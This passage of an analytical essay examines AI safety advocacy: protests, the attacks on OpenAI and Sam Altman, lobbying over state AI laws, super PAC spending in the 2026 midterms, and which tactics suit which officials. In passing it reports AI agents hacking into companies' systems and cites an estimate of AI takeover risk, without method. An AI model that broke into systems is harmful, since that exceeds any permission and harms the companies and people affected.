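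Opponents of data centres have been in a stronger position. Nolan (2026), in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*, reports that local resistance blocked or delayed 20 proposed projects, worth $98 billion in total, between April and June 2025. A developer usually needs permission from local officials, who may lose their seats if they anger nearby residents. Such campaigns can win without persuading anyone that AI is dangerous. Their value to AI safety is less clear, since a company can often build somewhere else.

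### Did protest bring in recruits, or did the news?

PauseAI UK has grown a lot since its first protest in 2023, when two people stood outside Google DeepMind's London office. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people signed up within days in September 2026, after news that AI agents had hacked companies and a widely reported warning of a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. The group's protest outside Downing Street on 15 September came later, so it can't have caused the surge in sign-ups.

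Earlier protests may still have helped. People who became frightened in September could join an organisation that already had a name, a website and a clear demand, partly because a few activists had kept it going while hardly anyone was interested. Some campaigners defend small protests as the only way to get to big ones. PauseAI UK's history is consistent with that, although outside events caused the sudden growth.

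Signing up takes much less commitment than marching. Even if only 20,000 people had joined in September, the thousand who marched in November would be one in 20 of them. The list of names may be more useful in elections than the march. Spread evenly over Britain's 650 constituencies, 20,000 supporters would be about 30 in each, enough to start a local group.

When company leaders start to sound like protesters, protest may not be the cause. Trazzi announced the march on San Francisco's City Hall after a week in which, he wrote, both Amodei and Altman had argued for government intervention in the pace of frontier development. His group had already been demanding something similar, but this march was a response to the executives' statements. Earlier marches might have influenced the executives, but so might the hacking incidents, worried employees or the hope of shaping any future rules.

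### Threats and a firebomb

On 21 November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors after learning of a threat from someone associated with StopAI. WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* describes a police scanner recording that included an allegation that the man might have bought weapons. StopAI identified him as Kirchner, its co-founder. It said he had assaulted a member who refused him access to funds, and that he had renounced nonviolence. It also said it had expelled him, told the police and warned the companies. He was still missing in April 2026. PauseAI US condemned the threat and said it had never worked with StopAI.

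On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home. About an hour later, police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to smash the glass doors with a chair. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). The suspect had a manifesto that warned of human extinction from AI. Two days later police arrested two more people after someone fired a gun near Altman's property, but according to Nolan it was unclear whether Altman was the target.

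PauseAI condemned the firebombing. Its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says the suspect had joined PauseAI's public chat server on Discord about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about one that was ambiguous. He had no role in PauseAI and attended none of its events. StopAI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after being told it would.

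Opponents still used the attack against the movement. The technology investor Garry Tan, in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, called the suspect a "PauseAI member" and the attack the predictable result of the movement's ideology. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longtime critic of these groups, made a more careful argument to Goldman. She accepted that Elmore never advocates violence, but argued that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise young, anxious followers. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing groups that want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology.

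The groups reply that peaceful organising gives frightened people a better outlet. Valerie Sizemore, one of StopAI's leaders, said the attack made it more important "to give people something other than violence to do". Both arguments could be partly true. StopAI's rule against talk of violence made the suspect stop posting, but it did not prevent the attack. One case can't show whether such groups calm more people than they alarm.

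The movement suffered some harm whichever argument is right. Elmore was travelling to Washington for a lawful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened, and faced questions about a firebomb on landing. Zvi Mowshowitz, a prominent commentator on AI risk, wrote in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that violence is immoral and that nothing damages a cause more.

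### Has the public turned against the protesters?

National polls show no obvious backlash. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) compares surveys from before and after the firebombing, one ending in March and the other running from 16 June to 19 July. Americans' views of AI and their demand for regulation held steady, while opposition to new local data centres rose from 49% to 61%. However, national polls would miss a small effect, and most respondents may never have heard of PauseAI or StopAI.

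The survey doesn't show how people react when they do hear about an AI protest. A 2023 study on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Go Mobilize*, examined European protests against genetically modified crops because there was no significant research on AI protests. Some newer work is about messages rather than tactics. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) examines how to describe AI risk so that people mobilise, and uses earlier movements to argue that making the public care more about an issue can change policy. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* proposes experiments to test such messages.

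AI safety advocates who dislike protest also have to rely on evidence from other movements. *Don't associate AI safety with activism*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites experiments by Feinberg and colleagues in which extreme actions reduced support for a movement. Those experiments are a good reason to avoid chaining doors shut, but they are much less relevant to a lawful march. Other critics fear that protests will make AI risk look like a fringe concern to people who are new to it. That worry was reasonable in 2023, when two people were standing outside DeepMind, but there is less reason for it now that people are joining PauseAI because of what they have seen in the news.

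A trial like Vandeweerdt's on climate protest, but using articles about the Washington sit-in or the London marches, would be better evidence than any of these analogies.

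## Have lobbying and electoral pressure moved officials on AI?

Lobbying has helped stop a federal AI law that the industry wanted, but it has not yet won AI safety advocates the national laws they want in the United States or Britain. The effect of electoral pressure is harder to judge. Rival groups of donors spent more than $70 million on the 2026 midterms, and the industry's main network lost nearly every close race it entered that November. But most of the Republicans the pro-safety side supported also lost, in a year when voters turned heavily against their party.

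### Defending state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Trump administration supported the ban and Republicans controlled both chambers, so the context looked very unfavourable for the ban's opponents. They relied mainly on open letters. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors wrote to Congress against the ban. Child-safety groups, unions and musicians also objected, as did AI safety advocates, who were a small part of the coalition.

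On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had negotiated a shorter ban with exemptions for child safety and for laws like her state's, which forbids using AI to imitate musicians' voices. She then decided that the exemptions were too weak and moved to delete the whole provision.

That margin makes the victory look bigger than it was. If all 47 senators on the Democratic side opposed the ban, deleting it took only four Republican votes. Once deletion had enough votes, the other Republicans had little to gain from opposing it. Even Ted Cruz, who had led the Senate effort to pass the ban, voted to delete it. The letters may have changed only a few senators' minds.

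Limited pressure still won in Washington under a hostile administration, where political mediation theory predicts it will probably fail. A defender of the theory could reply that the context was more favourable than it looked, because the coalition wanted to keep existing laws, had allies in both parties, and needed only a handful of Republicans. That is reasonable, but it is a judgement made after the result was known, like the attempt to explain away Kansas's generous pensions.

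The later attempts to override state laws are a fairer test, because the decision-makers changed while the opposition and its methods stayed much the same. The Brennan Center (2025) reported that supporters of the ban were soon planning a new version.

| Attempt | Who had to agree | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, May to July 2025 | A majority in each chamber | The Senate deleted it |
| Annual defence bill, late 2025 | Both chambers, with 60 senators to end debate | Congressional leaders left it out |
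| Executive order, December 2025 | Trump alone | He signed it |
| White House framework, March 2026, and draft House bill, June 2026 | Both chambers, with 60 senators to end debate | Congress passed no override |

Mild pressure on officials was enough to block the AI industry when it needed many of them to agree, but not when it needed only one. Trump wanted to override state AI laws and could sign an order without anyone's vote. According to Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, the order told his administration to sue states that regulate AI and withhold money from them. But it could not repeal their laws, and according to Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, the industry's allies then needed Congress to deliver what the order had promised. They tried in 2026 and failed, and Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, judged that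 the Democrats' victory had upended the plan.

The aim of blocking therefore explains much of the success, and state politicians' self-interest explains some of the rest. The foreign-policy think tank CFR counted more than 1,200 AI-related bills introduced by state lawmakers in 2025, so many state politicians had their own work to protect. They also had much better access to their senators than an advocacy group does. Advocates who want Congress to pass a frontier AI law can't count on the same help from them.

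### A hundred signatures in Westminster

The group ControlAI's campaign in Britain is an almost pure example of limited pressure. Its staff asked parliamentarians for private meetings, explained why some leading scientists think advanced AI could cause human extinction, and invited them to support a public statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful systems. By May 2025 it had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, by its own count. By December 2025 more than 100 had publicly backed the campaign.

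Most of these politicians seem to have been indifferent, in the sense that nobody had given them a reason to think about the subject. The briefings worked well on them, as the theory would predict for such a small request. Supporting a statement takes a few minutes and makes few enemies, and the supporters in the House of Lords don't answer to voters.

By December 2026 Labour had still not passed the binding rules it promised in 2024, which are close to what the statement asks for. The statement's 100 supporters are at most 7% of the two Houses' members, who number about 1,450. In Britain the government also decides which bills get time for debate, and a backbencher usually can't force a vote on one.

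A rebellion over welfare shows how a similar number of signatures can change policy when they carry a threat. In June 2025 more than 120 Labour MPs signed an amendment that would have blocked the government's cuts to disability benefits. Ministers saw that they could lose the vote and gave up most of the cuts within about a week. Those MPs all belonged to the governing party and were trying to stop a bill, which is easier than getting one passed. But they had also told ministers what would happen if the government refused, while ControlAI's supporters had only stated their views.

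Supporters of quiet persuasion argue, plausibly, that MPs won't risk their careers over a danger they have never heard of, and that a hundred informed parliamentarians might matter a great deal after an accident, when ministers have to act quickly and look for proposals. Briefings are also cheap. But to change policy, some supportive MPs would have to take political risks, such as withholding votes the government needs.

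### The industry organises

Eight weeks after the Senate deleted the ban on state laws, a group of AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates they support. Fortune (2025) reported that the network had $100 million, with backing from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It planned to support friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back. Organising on that scale takes time, so its founders may have started before the vote. They wanted a single, light set of national rules that would override state laws, which they had just failed to get from Congress.

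They copied a method that had seemed to work for cryptocurrency companies. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes it as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who favour regulations the industry opposes, and rewarding allies in both parties. The crypto industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024 and took credit almost at once. After that, it hardly had to spell out the threat to other senators.

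Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, launched some months after Leading the Future. Anthropic has given Public First's nonprofit arm $40 million, according to *The AI Factions*, Gage's (2026) guide to groups trying to influence AI policy. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the use of its donations on elections, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises Public First for raising money through a nonprofit that can hide its donors, while Leading the Future names its donors.

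Neither network is a movement in the sense used by political mediation theory. One draws on money from OpenAI's president and investors, and the other on money from a competitor. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), the technology critic Molly White says their fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". The midterms therefore tested whether donors could make officials fear losing their seats over AI, and they provide much less evidence about whether ordinary citizens could.

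According to Gage's figures from federal filings up to 6 November 2026, the pro-safety side spent $44.4 million supporting or opposing candidates, while the industry spent $27.9 million. The pro-safety total includes two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which focus on defeating candidates they see as too close to the AI industry. White's separate tracker puts total spending by AI super PACs at $79 million.

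Leading the Future had raised far more than its side spent on candidates. In April it announced that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), and it had just over $20 million left after the elections. The filings Gage uses cover only spending for or against federal candidates, so they leave out state races, running costs and advertisements about issues, which may account for much of the gap.

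### One primary in Manhattan

By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against a single candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a member of New York's state assembly who had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law, was running for an open seat in Congress. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Together these amounts slightly exceed Sledge's $21.3 million, probably because the counts differ in what they include. Bores finished second in the June primary.

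The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and was the retiring congressman's choice to succeed him, so the industry may have gained no votes on AI bills for its $8 million. Public First spent nearly twice as much and failed to elect the best-known supporter of its cause. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology industry group, told Fortune (2026) that it was too early to call either side's strategy a success or a failure.

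The race could still have discouraged other legislators from writing AI laws, however Lasher would vote. Bores said in his concession speech that powerful people had "decided they wanted to make me an example" (NOTUS, *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*). An ambitious state lawmaker who noticed only that Bores wrote an AI law, attracted millions of dollars in attacks and lost would have reason to write a law about something else. One who also noticed Lasher's position, or the $15 million in support for Bores, would have less reason to worry. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) doubted that the result would scare future candidates away from AI safety.

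After New York the industry became more cautious. By late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. The campaign finance observers he interviewed thought the donors had realised how much voters disliked data centres and the threat to jobs.

### November followed party lines

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. It spent the most on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. The total was $4.8 million according to press accounts, or $3.2 million according to the federal records that Gage uses. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Candidates backed by the network also lost competitive House races in Montana and North Carolina.

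Two of Public First's claims about the results look doubtful when the races Gage names are sorted by party. Its spokesman called the results a crushing blow to the industry, and its leader, Brad Carson, said the group had shown its might.

| Network | Democrats it supported | Republicans it supported |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, excluding safe seats | 1 of 1 won | 0 of 3 won |
| Public First | 4 of 4 won | 1 of 5 won |

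All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, regardless of which network supported them. In one Florida district, the networks supported opposing candidates, and the industry network's candidate, a Democrat, won. If AI money had decided these races, Public First's Republicans should have done clearly better than Leading the Future's. They won one of their five races, which is hardly distinguishable from Leading the Future's none of three. A better test would be whether these candidates beat expectations by more than similar candidates who received no AI money.

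Gage also credits Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance with a perfect record because all 11 of their targets lost. That count includes Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice, since both groups opposed him, so the groups had ten targets. Nine were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage herself warns that the effects of the spending and the national swing are hard to separate. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat from Los Angeles. The swing can't easily explain his defeat, but many other things could have decided a single race.

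### Did AI cost anyone votes?

How well an electoral threat works depends on what officials believe about past elections. Officials can't observe the chance that a sanction will take effect (p in the worked example), so they infer it from who lost last time and why. Campaigners know this, so they compete to explain the result after an election.

A super PAC can look more influential than it is by supporting candidates who were already likely to win. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, examined the crypto super PAC Fairshake's claim to have supported winners in about 92% of its races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The crypto industry also spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. White argues that much of the super PACs' leverage in Congress came from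 fear of their dominance, which is now much weaker.

Leading the Future had similarly inflated its record of wins. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* found that the group's Republican arm had spent over $1.2 million on two primary candidates whose races were never close.

When a legislator stops fearing the industry, the effect can be the same as if a movement had pressed her harder. Suppose she puts the benefit of supporting an AI safety bill at 4, the ordinary downside at 1, and the harm of losing her seat at 20. If she thinks industry money has a one in four chance of unseating her for supporting the bill, that risk adds 5 to the downside, making it 6, and she doesn't support it. If the midterms persuade her that the chance is only one in ten, the downside falls to 3 and she supports the bill, even though AI safety advocates have not threatened or promised her anything.

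Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects the midterms to make members of Congress less afraid of the industry's money. That is compatible with his view that AI decided few votes outside local contests, because the defeat of the industry's candidates can weaken its threat even if they lost for reasons unrelated to AI. But this does not mean that officials now fear voters who want AI safety laws.

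Polls on how much voters cared about AI gave very different results, probably because they asked different questions. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a New York Times/Siena poll in which fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue in deciding their vote. In an NBC exit poll, which Gage cites, 56% called them a crucial or major factor. A voter can name only one most important issue but can call several issues a major factor. Neither poll shows how many people voted differently because of AI, which is what a politician needs to know.

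Even a small number of voters could decide a close election. If a candidate leads by 50.5% to 49.5% and 1% of all voters switch from her to her opponent, she loses by the same margin. Carson uses this argument to support concentrating on small groups of voters who care intensely about an issue. Hashim and colleagues point out that guns and abortion have swung elections without being among most voters' top five issues. But the intense voters have to be willing to change sides. People who care most about AI but would have voted Democratic anyway give a Republican no reason to reconsider.

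Data centres were different, because in some places voters could decide on them directly. Local measures went against the industry in 40 of 41 cases, and those votes were clearly about data centres. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a report that Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. Most of the messages were about electricity bills, tax breaks and jobs. Very few seem to have concerned catastrophic risk, though one campaign in Montana broadcast a warning from the safety researcher Paul Christiano that AI might cause human extinction.

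The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* gives AI more credit for the overall result, attributing the Democrats' victories at least partly to their use of voters' anxiety about AI and technology. That may be right, since a theme can help a party without being anyone's main reason to vote for it. Even so, the victories would be better evidence that attacking technology companies is popular than that refusing to regulate frontier models is politically dangerous.

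### Who changed position?

The clearest change was in how Democrats campaigned before election day. According to Gizmodo, Bores claimed shortly before the June primary that party leaders were telling candidates in competitive races to avoid talking about AI. He had a stake in the issue, so he may have exaggerated. By late October, the public guidance that the Democrats' House campaign committee posts for allied groups mentioned AI and data centres in almost half of the key battleground races. Hashim and colleagues think such choices show what campaigns believe moves votes better than polls do. On the Republican side, a super PAC that Trump supports also campaigned on the issue, attacking Democrats for their links to data centres.

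Companies adjusted as well. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. After the vote, the law firm WilmerHale advised its corporate clients in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) to prepare for hearings, document requests and subpoenas, and to think carefully before making voluntary commitments. This advice suggests companies now have something to fear from Congress, and it could make them less willing to promise safety measures that a committee might later hold them to.

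Members of Congress who gave way to pressure are much harder to find. Lori Trahan dropped the override of state laws from her bill, but she was already sympathetic, and her party's victory had made compromise less necessary. Nathaniel Moran urged his fellow Republicans in December to offer safeguards, but he may have held that view all along. Celeste Maloy was still the only Republican behind any of the three main frontier AI proposals.

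So far the midterms seem to have changed Congress's position on AI mainly by replacing its members, and AI was at most a small part of why voters replaced them. Leading the Future has money left and says it is committed to several elections, so legislators can expect more pressure from the industry before 2028. WilmerHale puts the Democrats at 55 Senate seats. Even if they all agree on a bill, they need five Republicans to end debate and 12 to override a veto. How those Republicans vote in 2027 will be the first good evidence of whether the elections frightened legislators.

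## Which tactics suit AI safety advocates where few officials will act?

AI safety advocates probably shouldn't threaten to unseat most officials who are doing nothing about AI. Many of these officials are indifferent and have never heard a good case for acting. Many of the hostile ones hold seats that no AI safety group could take from them. Electoral threats suit hostile officials who might lose. In other cases, advocates can turn to companies, state governments and the European Commission, and keep a bill ready for the weeks after a serious accident.

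This advice draws on political mediation theory, whose best evidence comes from a campaign for old-age pensions. The theory's central idea, that officials respond to what they stand to gain or lose, should apply to AI too, but the advice to threaten hostile officials at the polls applies less well.

### From pensions to AI

The Townsend Plan's supporters knew that a pension would benefit them personally, and they could vote for whoever promised one. Everybody would benefit from avoiding an AI catastrophe, so no group of voters has a special reason to demand it. Voters also couldn't tell when they had won because, as Leicht points out in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), nobody can see a fall in the risk of extinction. Both problems weaken a threat to vote officials out. Parents, workers and people living near data centres have more immediate complaints about AI and could add their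 votes, but many of them want different laws from those safety advocates want. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) argues that advocates shouldn't open with extinction. It discusses a randomised trial by Social Change Lab of how willing 3,467 British adults were to act on different AI harms.

Amenta and colleagues warn that research on large movements may have few implications for small ones. The Townsend Plan enrolled at least 1% of American adults, which today would be about 2.7 million people. AI safety groups are far smaller, though they have wealthy supporters. In *The Flood* (2026), Leicht expects many employees of AI companies who care about safety to become wealthy as their employers go public, and to spend some of the money on politics. These donors can fund campaigns in other states but can't vote there.

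AI also involves great wealth and national security. Amenta and colleagues associate both with weak movements, because powerful opponents are likely to work against them inside and outside government. They cite Marco Giugni's finding that the antiwar movement had no influence on military spending. But national security gives AI safety advocates an argument that pensioners never had, as the Trump administration's reaction to Mythos showed.

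Pensioners knew from their own lives that they were poor, whereas the case for AI safety relies heavily on experts' judgements about systems that don't exist yet. This favours limited pressure, since a respected scientist can influence an official who has never thought about the subject, and threats might make the scientist look like just another lobbyist. But experts have started to lose that respect. Leicht observes in *No more neutral experts* that anyone can quickly look up which side an expert took over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and that opponents can use this to discredit the expert.

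AI safety advocates have one advantage over the pension movement, because a few companies could reduce the danger before any law passes. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, note that the leading developers could in theory slow down at any time. But a company that slows alone may lose its lead. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who co-founded the French Center for AI Safety, argues in *The current bottleneck is political will* (2026) that companies under competitive pressure don't adopt even basic safety practices, so governments have to enforce them. Pressure on companies therefore suits measures that one company can take alone without falling behind. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, according to Huamani (2026) in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*.

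Electoral pressure is a weaker tactic when a demand depends on other countries acting. A state could pay generous pensions whatever its neighbours did, but an American AI slowdown would achieve much less if Chinese developers carried on, and American voters can't vote Chinese officials out. An audit law needs no treaty, but advocates who want a slowdown think action by other countries matters a great deal. Segerie cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who tentatively puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% with roughly today's level of effort and about 7% with a strong, enforced international agreement that includes a slowdown.

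### How much time is there?

Electoral pressure is slow. The next congressional elections are in November 2028, and a network that could frighten incumbents across the country might take longer than that to build. The leader of PauseAI UK takes hope from the British campaign against slavery, which was also slow. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes that the campaign's main committee formed in 1787, and that Parliament banned the slave trade 20 years later and took about three more decades to abolish slavery itself.

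Whether advocates have time for slow work depends on how soon they expect AI to become dangerous. Suppose electoral organising has a 40% chance of winning a strong safety law but takes six years, while a campaign aimed at agencies and companies has a 15% chance of winning the same protection within one year. Suppose also that each year carries some chance that the protection will come too late.

| Chance each year that it becomes too late | Slow campaign wins in time | Quick campaign wins in time |
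|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 14% |
| 25% | 7% | 11% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why two advocates who agree about politics can disagree about tactics. The one who expects danger within a few years should prefer the quick campaign, even though it is less likely to achieve its aim. But urgency doesn't justify a tactic that doesn't work. Blockades take only days to organise, yet those at OpenAI's offices have won no visible concession.

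Electoral work can also influence legislators before election day, because they start worrying about challengers long before anyone votes. Advocates may also need to hurry sympathetic officials. Mills and Curi (2026), in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*, describe Democrats using anxiety about AI to rally voters for the next presidential race. A party that expects to win votes from a grievance has some reason to leave it unresolved. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver safeguards. Advocates who believe time is short should press her colleagues not to wait, particularly as Hashim expects a tough frontier AI law to pass in the first few months of 2027.

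### Quiet persuasion

Segerie used to campaign mainly in public and now works mostly behind the scenes. In *The invisible side of AI governance* (2026), he calls his old style "the bazooka", meaning that the advocate delivers urgent talking points regardless of what the official needs. That is tolerable in a parliament, where there are hundreds of members to approach. In the French executive, three or four people may decide AI policy, and they all know one another, so one bad meeting can lose the advocate access to all of them. He recommends helping officials with whatever they are working on that month. Weeks or months later, they may call with a question about severe risks, and by then they trust the advocate's answer.

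Segerie gives a modest example from his own work. He and his colleagues worked on the questions that companies answer under the Hiroshima AI Process, an international scheme for reporting on safety practices. They made sure the questions covered whistleblower protection and the level at which a severe risk becomes unreasonable.

A commenter who works on AI policy in France replied that people who work quietly have no way to correct their mistakes, because nobody outside can see or criticise what they do. Trusted advisers also have an incentive to avoid unwelcome subjects. Segerie accepts that an adviser who never explains the real danger becomes a sycophant. He also concedes that advisers can lose their access at an election, and that much of his strategy would have to wait if the United States refused to cooperate until 2028.

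Many supporters of persuasion also fear that pressure will make AI safety a partisan cause. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US, whose group holds protests, told Transformer that American climate politics had become polarised and that AI must avoid this "at all costs". *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* (2026) proposes that advocates take only the political positions that preventing catastrophe requires. Advocates who voice views on immigration or the Middle East only lose credibility with people who disagree.

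Keeping quiet may not prevent polarisation, since Democrats have their own reasons to make AI an issue. Giving Republicans reasons to support safeguards seems more useful, because a Senate bill will need some Republican votes even after the Democrats' landslide. *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes one attempt to win conservative support.

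### Open pressure

Gabriel Alfour, who designed the strategy of the British group ControlAI, thinks AI safety has lost about a decade to caution. In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026), he argues that most lawmakers already know extinction is bad but need someone to tell them that leading scientists consider it possible. He says advocates who feared sounding extreme never told them. By February 2026 ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 had supported its campaign, although experts had warned the group that politicians wouldn't listen.

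One reader counted only 35 members of the House of Commons among the 112 and pointed out that 33 MPs had just signed a motion about chatbots. The reader looked up five of the 35 and found only one who had spoken about superintelligence. Alfour answered that he was only claiming the experts were wrong to say politicians couldn't hear about extinction. He is right about that, but his evidence doesn't show that candour about extinction will get a law passed.

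ControlAI also pays online video creators to reach the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that one paid YouTube collaboration drew 1.6 million views, while all the videos on the group's own channel drew just over 8,000 across 2025 and 2026. Paid collaborations are an efficient way to inform people, but they put no pressure on officials unless viewers act afterwards.

Other campaigners want to build a political force that officials would fear. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that AI safety can't match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with people who already have grievances about jobs, surveillance, children or data centres, since these are the people who will turn up.

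Leicht thinks such an alliance would slip out of safety advocates' control. Useful AI policies change quickly, and a movement can't easily abandon the demand that brought its members together. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, a 2023 model, would now be demanding something unworkable. Simpler, angrier demands would also tend to crowd out demands about catastrophe. He adds that legislators respect public anger because they think it is genuine, and will discount it if they learn that safety donors paid to organise it.

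McCoy replies that Congress will legislate on AI in any case and that organised groups will decide what the laws contain, so if safety advocates stay away, the laws will leave out their concerns. In the midterms, voters turned out against data centres, as McCoy would expect, but few of the campaigns had anything to do with catastrophic risk, which is close to what Leicht feared.

### Separate organisations

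By July 2026 Leicht was arguing in *The Flood* for many separate safety organisations, and he told donors who believe in a pause to fund groups that call for one. A Republican who cares about national security and a left-wing critic of billionaires might both support a safety law, but neither wants to hear the case for it from the other's allies. Concentrating the money in two or three groups also makes the cause easier to oppose, because the industry then knows which candidates to attack, as the fight over Alex Bores's primary showed.

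Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab makes a similar case from the climate movement, where some groups try to change how the public thinks while others pursue particular policies. She told Transformer that this division of work succeeds because the groups agree on an overall goal. AI campaigners have no such agreement. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how even those who focus on catastrophe disagree about whether to urge developers to stop or to keep the most responsible ones in the lead. Groups that want Anthropic to stop and groups that want it to win will therefore hinder each other.

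Dividing the work among several groups seems better than consolidating it in one. Leicht also takes seriously the argument that one well-funded group with one plan can put more pressure on the right target, but nobody knows what the right target is. The groups need to be separate, because if the same donors pay for both the adviser and the protesters, a journalist will find out, and officials who trusted the adviser may feel deceived.

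### Matching tactics to officials

| Who decides | Most suitable tactics | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic officials | Drafting, evidence, visible local support, and pressure on the leaders who schedule votes | They lack time, detail or votes. Attacking them risks losing an ally |
| Indifferent officials | Private briefings, then approaches from constituents and groups they already listen to | They have little reason to refuse, so a small incentive may be enough |
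| Hostile officials in competitive seats | A threat or offer of electoral support that depends on their position | They could lose, and they can protect themselves by changing position |
| Hostile officials in safe seats | Going round them through party leaders, other committees, must-pass bills or their business backers | They won't believe an electoral threat, and a failed one advertises weakness |
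| No reachable official | Companies and their staff, states, foreign regulators and courts, with a bill held in reserve | Another body may be able to deliver part of what the advocates want |

Advocates are already using electoral pressure. Guardrails Action sent a letter warning politicians of "active, mobilized opposition" if they didn't commit to safety regulations (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). A related super PAC targeted candidates of both parties in competitive districts (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). Both choices fit the theory, because candidates could avoid opposition by making the commitment, and targeting both parties made the campaign harder to dismiss as partisan. The timing was poor, because the letter appeared less than four weeks before the election, when most candidates had already settled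 their positions. Sending it in early 2027 would give legislators nearly two years to avoid opposition by supporting safety regulations.

A company's own technical staff can probably put the most pressure on it, because few people can do their jobs and rivals would gladly hire them. Huamani and Chan report that several industry leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026 after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the threat to humanity. The resignation may not have caused these calls, since AI agents had also been breaking into other companies' systems. Staff can also ask for things that outside protesters can't easily specify, such as a right to report concerns to the board. Outside campaigners are more likely to help by publicising what employees want and paying for legal advice than by blocking office entrances.

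Boycotts look weaker against AI developers than they were in Birmingham, because a developer that earns much of its money from other businesses can ignore many cancelled personal subscriptions. Advocates might do better to apply Young and Schwartz's strategy, getting a law's opponents to stop resisting it, through those business customers, who don't want to be embarrassed by a supplier's accident.

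States remain the best American venue for a new rule, but Trump has issued an order against state AI laws. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* reports that many legal experts expect court challenges to the order, but also that it may discourage new state laws whatever the courts decide. Advocates can reduce that effect by promising a state's lawyers expert help before a bill passes.

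Europe already has an AI law, and Segerie thinks its value depends on how well the Commission's AI Office enforces it and whether a senior commissioner will issue fines during an international crisis. Advocates can supply evidence of violations and encourage member states to back the Commission when Washington objects. In his reading, the law doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally, which is a large gap.

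Courts are more useful to advocates for defending existing laws than for suing AI developers. Advocates need good lawyers and a good case, and a state law under federal attack gives them a client and a text to defend. Suing a developer requires a plaintiff whom its model has already harmed. There may be one after a hacking incident, but not for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Companies can also use the courts, for instance by arguing that a duty to disclose safety information violates their freedom of speech.

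### A bill in the drawer

Within weeks, a serious incident can make an indifferent government eager to act, and officials then use whatever tools are available, as the Trump administration did with export controls in June 2026. Segerie suggests that advocates may be most useful in telling officials what to do, since the risk will be obvious after an unmistakable accident. He thinks, however, that after Mythos officials took hacking more seriously but not biological weapons or loss of control.

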